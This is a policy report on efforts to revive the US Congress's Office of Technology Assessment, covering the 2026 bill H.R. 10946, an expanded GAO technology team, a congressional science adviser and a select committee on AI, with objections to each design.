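The US Congress has no office like Germany's TAB, though some members have been trying to reopen OTA since 2001. Their latest bill, from October 2026, would bring it back as the Congressional Office of Technology. Congress could also strengthen STAA, appoint its own science adviser or set up a committee on AI.

### Attempts to revive OTA, 2001–2025

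Reopening OTA mainly required funding, because the 1972 Act was still in force. The table shows the main attempts to reopen it. Most of them appear in the Congressional Research Service's history of the office, which ends in 2020.

| Year | Proposal | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | Bills from Rush Holt | $20 million a year | Stalled in committee |
| 2007 | Part of an energy bill from Senator Chuck Hagel | $25 million a year | Stalled in committee |
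| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments to spending bills | $2.5 million | Failed in the House |
| 2016 to 2018 | Mark Takano's amendments to spending bills | $2.5 million in 2016 and 2018 | Failed in the House |
| 2019 | A House spending bill | $6 million | Final law left it out |
| 2019, 2022 and 2023 | Takano's bills to reform OTA | No amount stated in 2023 | Stalled in committee |
| 2025 | Letter from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | No office followed |

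Holt's 2001 bill had 87 cosponsors, but he was a Democrat in a House run by Republicans, who had closed OTA. He later asked for much less money and proposed to take it from a fund for the House's historic buildings. Takano, a California Democrat, then proposed similar amendments. The House rejected his 2018 amendment by 195 votes to 217, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 761 to House Bill 5895* (2018). The margin was half that of the 2016 vote.

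Republican opposition does not explain every failure. In 2007, when Democrats controlled both chambers, the Senate Appropriations Committee decided against a separate office "owing to budget constraints" and recommended funding technology assessment at GAO instead.

The best chance to revive OTA came in 2019, after Democrats regained the House. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to start rebuilding the office. The Congressional Research Service says the full House also approved the money, while Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) mention only a voice vote in committee. According to Thomas's *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (2019), Senate appropriators gave OTA nothing because they were waiting for a study that Congress had ordered. That study, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019),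 came out in November and advised Congress to strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. The final spending law, five weeks later, included no money for OTA.

The Academy's reasoning was partly circular. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, testified that he doubted a new office would have lasting support because Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive OTA. The panel's advice made a revival even less likely. Yuri Beckelman, Takano's deputy chief of staff, objected that Congress should decide for itself what it could defend. But McCord's concern was reasonable, because a shift of a few votes could end funding for an office that had first won it by a narrow margin.

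Takano's reform bills had even less success. The 2019 version had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019), and the next two had no Republican sponsors in the House. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored Senate versions in 2019 and 2023. Democrats controlled the House in 2019 and 2022, so their leaders could have brought Takano's bills to a vote, but they evidently had other priorities.

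STAA's growth also weakened the case for a new office. A House committee on modernising Congress had called for a new OTA, but later marked its recommendation as partly implemented because of STAA's work, according to a letter from Rep. Mark Takano's office (2023). By 2025 supporters had lost their main Republican ally, Tillis, whose staff said he did not intend to sponsor another bill (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). That year's letter asking for $6 million went to a Republican subcommittee chairman whose party soon proposed deep cuts to GAO.

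Agencies sometimes return after a long gap. In 1995, Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how federal agencies work, but it restarted the conference in 2009 with $1.5 million.

### H.R. 10946

Takano introduced H.R. 10946 on 29 October 2026 with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. According to MeriTalk, the bill would amend the 1972 Act, so the office would presumably keep OTA's right to information from federal agencies and its board's power to subpoena companies. Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* mentions any new right of access to AI developers.

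**Name and board.** OTA would become the Congressional Office of Technology. Supporters proposed the same name in 2019 to "shed the baggage of the past", according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill’s Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*. OTA's board would remain, and it would set research priorities and approve major assessments. The U.S. House of Representatives' earlier *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) would have had the majority and minority leaders of each chamber jointly appoint the board's members. This could have given each party members it trusted, but either leader could have delayed the appointments by refusing to agree.

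**Help for individual members.** Any member or committee could ask for technical assistance without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 calendar days. This is probably the most useful change to OTA's old rules. For example, a member could find out before a vote whether a bill's definition of frontier AI would cover a small company's model. The 2023 bill set no deadline for replies and limited quick help to what the staff could provide from existing research and their own expertise. Without a similar limit, staff might have to rush answers to questions that need new research.

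The office would do horizon scanning, which means looking for important trends in science and technology and telling Congress about them. The National Academy of Public Administration described these scans as reports of 20 to 60 pages that identify issues Congress may face and estimate when they will arise. Congress wanted similar early warning in 1972.

**Balance between the parties.** The board would have to balance, as far as practical, the number of formal assessments the office does for each party's members. The director would report each year on requests and completed work by party, and the board would publish the figures. If Republicans asked for 30 assessments and Democrats for ten, the office could do ten for each, but it would have to turn down 20 Republican requests that might have been more important. Even if the numbers were equal, the reports could differ in size and content.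 The quarrel over missile defence was about OTA's findings and its choice of experts, so counting requests would not have settled it.

The office would publish its completed assessments. The 2023 bill would also have required this, while keeping the 1972 Act's exceptions for secret and confidential material. An office assessing AI would need such exceptions for subjects like the 2026 cryptography findings.

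Scientists and engineers could join the office on loan from universities, companies and research institutes for up to a year, under rules to limit conflicts of interest. This might attract people who would not give up a career in AI for a government salary. But OTA's full assessments usually took longer than a year, so many of these specialists would leave before the office finished one. They would be more useful for short reviews.

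**Coordination.** The office would have to coordinate its assessments with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication.

The bill specifies no funding, but FedScoop reports that the most recent request was for $6 million. At the cost per person that GAO estimated for STAA in 2020, that would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for contractors, panels or office space. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a year, each employee would have to answer about 19 in addition to working on assessments.

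Takano introduced the bill about two months before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress may be friendlier, because Democrats are about to take power and Obernolte's support makes the bill harder to dismiss as a Democratic project.

### A larger STAA

Congress could instead build on the team it already has at GAO. In September 2025 GAO told Duffany that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019, along with short explainers. One of the explainers, on AI agents, was two pages long. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said the team could meet "almost any" need Congress had for advice on science and technology.

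Others doubt that an auditing agency is the right place for this work. A 2018 Washington Post editorial, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that GAO lacked a large permanent staff of subject experts legislators could build relationships with. GAO set up STAA the following year, so this criticism is partly out of date. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute still thought in 2025 that Congress needed an independent assessment office with its own appropriation, though he found it hard to imagine Congress creating one in the current circumstances.

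The Tech FUTURES Act, a July 2026 draft from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would authorise STAA by statute for ten years. Any member of Congress could request its help, and at the start of each Congress it would tell every member and committee which subjects it could analyse. It could also give classified briefings. On request, it would evaluate technology assessments and recommendations that the president or a federal agency had sent to Congress. For example, if the administration sent Congress its tests of an AI model, a committee could ask STAA to check them.

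The draft would authorise $13.4 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A summary from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology incorrectly says that the draft itself would appropriate it. At GAO's 2020 cost per person, that sum would pay for only about half the staff STAA had in 2022. GAO would have to list the office separately in its budget requests, which would let members see what STAA costs but give opponents an obvious item to cut.

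### A science adviser

In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration was mainly worried that Congress could not use the advice it already received. Some congressional staff told the Academy's researchers they were too busy to talk. The Academy proposed an eminent science adviser with a small office, who would help committees hire their own experts and commission studies of emerging trends. The adviser would also lead a council of existing agencies to reduce overlap.

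The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), another draft from July, would create a similar office. The adviser would have to come from STAA or the Congressional Research Service, and the deputy from the other. This should help the two agencies cooperate, but it rules out appointing a distinguished scientist from a university. The office could answer members' questions, lend staff to committees and require federal agencies to disclose information unless the law forbade it. It could not require companies to disclose information.

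The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint the adviser for five years. Both normally belong to their chamber's majority party, so a party that controlled both chambers could choose the adviser alone. Either chamber could also remove the adviser by resolution, which would let its majority dismiss an adviser whose advice it disliked. OTA's director was better protected, because neither party could dismiss him alone.

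### A select committee on AI

A select committee on AI would be a temporary panel of members of Congress. It could start hearings quickly and, if its chamber gave it the power, subpoena companies. Members would question witnesses themselves, much as OPECST's rapporteurs do in France, so they might take the findings more seriously. But they would still need someone to tell them whether a developer's testimony was accurate.

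A chamber can also ignore a select committee's recommendations. The House committee on modernising Congress voted to recommend a new OTA, but the House left the proposal out of the reforms it adopted in March 2020.

### The designs and OTA's weaknesses

| Design | Duplication | Speed | Protection against bias | Who can use it | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10946 | Overlaps with STAA | Quick help within 14 days | Equal board and a public count of requests by party | Every member and committee | No amount stated |
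| STAA under the Tech FUTURES Act | Little, because the team exists | No fixed deadline | GAO's independence and a duty to avoid partisan bias | Every member and committee | $13.4 million a year authorised |
| Science adviser under the Tech CONNECT Act | Some, if the office does its own research | No fixed deadline | Hiring without regard to party, but majority leaders choose the adviser | Every member and committee | No amount stated |
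| Select committee on AI | Overlaps with permanent committees | Can hold hearings quickly | Depends on how the parties divide the seats | Mainly its own members | Depends on the chamber |

Of the options, a new office would be the most open to the charge of duplication, which opponents also made against OTA. GAO already watches for new technologies, assesses them and answers members' questions. It gave technical assistance more than 1,100 times in 2024, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, though much of this probably didn't concern technology. Congress could reduce the overlap by moving STAA's assessors into the new office and leaving its auditors at GAO, but the assessors would then lose the protection of belonging to a larger agency.

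None of the designs would make a full assessment much faster. A two-week reply can explain a technology or point out a flaw in a bill, but it cannot replace workplace visits or a comparison of several policies. The 2023 bill did direct the office to share preliminary findings during a study, which could help a committee that has to vote before the final report is ready.

Perceived bias may be the hardest weakness to fix. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that doubts remain about OTA's model and political baggage, particularly among conservatives. Schuman and Zachary Graves have recommended more economic analysis and more attention to market-oriented approaches. Congress could also require every assessment to include at least one option that reduces the federal government's role. OTA's reports seldom included one, and conservatives might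 find such a requirement more convincing than equal numbers of requests.

Serving every member would give an office more potential defenders than OTA had. But if it took on more questions than it could answer well, it might disappoint the people whose support it needed.

All the designs would depend on annual funding. OTA's permanent statute did not protect its funding, and a ten-year authorisation would not guarantee STAA any. Congress could appropriate several years' money at once, but a later majority could take back whatever the office had not spent. In 1995 Congress took back $650,000 it had already given OTA, before ending the office's funding.

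### Advice on the proposed regulators

All these bodies would only advise or recommend. By contrast, each of the three main proposals for frontier AI would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three had become law by 4 December. The table gives examples of questions an advisory office could examine for each proposal.

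| Proposal | Distinctive features | A question for an advisory office |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan in the House | No binding federal safety standards | How would the regulator decide that a model was dangerous? |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | What would reviewers be likely to find, and how long would they need? |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Could developers insure against the liability, and could anyone enforce the limits? |

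An office could also show how rules that sound similar would have different effects. Suppose the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every six months. If every model had to wait two months for approval, the best approved agent could always handle tasks about 80 per cent as long as the best one developers had finished. But if a limit on capabilities lengthened the doubling time to a year, the effect would grow. After two years, agents could complete tasks four times as long as at the start, instead of 16 times. Members could understand this difference even if they disagreed about whether slower progress was desirable.

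Estimating what the delay achieved would be harder. A two-month review has little value if testers cannot find the dangers that matter, or if the developer can use the model internally during the review. An assessor could ask evaluators what they had found in similar periods, and compare the harm those findings prevented with the benefits that patients or businesses lost by waiting.

Congress shouldn't rely on the new regulator for this kind of advice. An agency in the Commerce Department would answer to the president, and its officials would have an interest in defending their own powers and record. If Congress created both bodies, it could give the advisory office the right to read the regulator's test results, under secrecy rules where necessary. Because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, an office that began work when the bill passed might have time to examine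 the draft rules before they applied.

A legislator can support a regulator and also want an adviser. Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of H.R. 10946, also co-authored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act with Trahan, according to *Press Releases* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

### Objections to a new office

#### Congress lacks will, not advice

Even The New Republic, which wants OTA back, describes Congress as "drowning in advice" on AI from lobbyists, think tanks, academics and the executive branch. A sceptic could conclude that members who don't act on this advice won't act on another report either. OTA's experience with missile defence partly supports this view. The long failure to revive OTA also suggests that most members don't see much need for it.

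An advisory office can help members who want to act on AI but do not know whom to believe, though it cannot make members want to act. The three proposals for a regulator suggest that at least some already do. OpenAI wants national safety requirements and industry-led standards, Anthropic has called for outside evaluators and slower development, and Nvidia argues that slowing down is unnecessary. All three companies have money at stake. Members also have less opportunity to examine such claims themselves, because the number of congressional hearings fell by 63 per cent between the Congress elected in 1978 and the one elected in 2014.

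#### Study becomes a reason to delay

Legislators can ask for a study to avoid making a decision. The Senate did something like this in 2019, when it put off funding OTA until it had a report on whether Congress needed better advice. With AI, an 18-month delay could leave dangerous models on the market and let companies establish practices that are hard to reverse.

A committee can guard against this by setting a date for its vote before it commissions the study, then using whatever findings are ready by that date. It can also act on points that are already clear, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, and wait for better evidence before deciding on a limit on capabilities. California acted within months of receiving its expert report, but its governor wanted a law. A committee that wants to avoid one can always find another question to study.

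#### Companies capture the experts

Under H.R. 10946, employees of AI companies could work for Congress for a year and then return to their employers. The Tech CONNECT Act would invite technology leaders to contribute to monthly briefings. Advice that favours the industry could be more persuasive coming from a neutral congressional office than from a lobbyist, because members would be less suspicious of it.

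Supporters reply that without public experts, legislators already get advice from companies. When Rep. Mark Takano and his colleagues asked for more technical staff in 2023, they warned that members' lack of expertise gave the corporate sector "an easy opportunity" to provide the advice itself, according to Takano's office. This is a good reason to have public experts, but it does not show that experts borrowed from outside employers would be independent. The advisory office could put a permanent employee in charge of every report, publish where its temporary staff came from, and keep them off work that affects their employers.

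Strict secrecy could keep evidence of safety problems from the public. Under the Tech FUTURES Act, fellows who join STAA for up to two years could not publicly disclose commercially valuable information. Companies would have less reason to fear that a fellow would pass their secrets to a rival, but some of the same information might show that a model was unsafe. The draft bill has no exception for safety, so Congress would have to decide who could release the information in that case.
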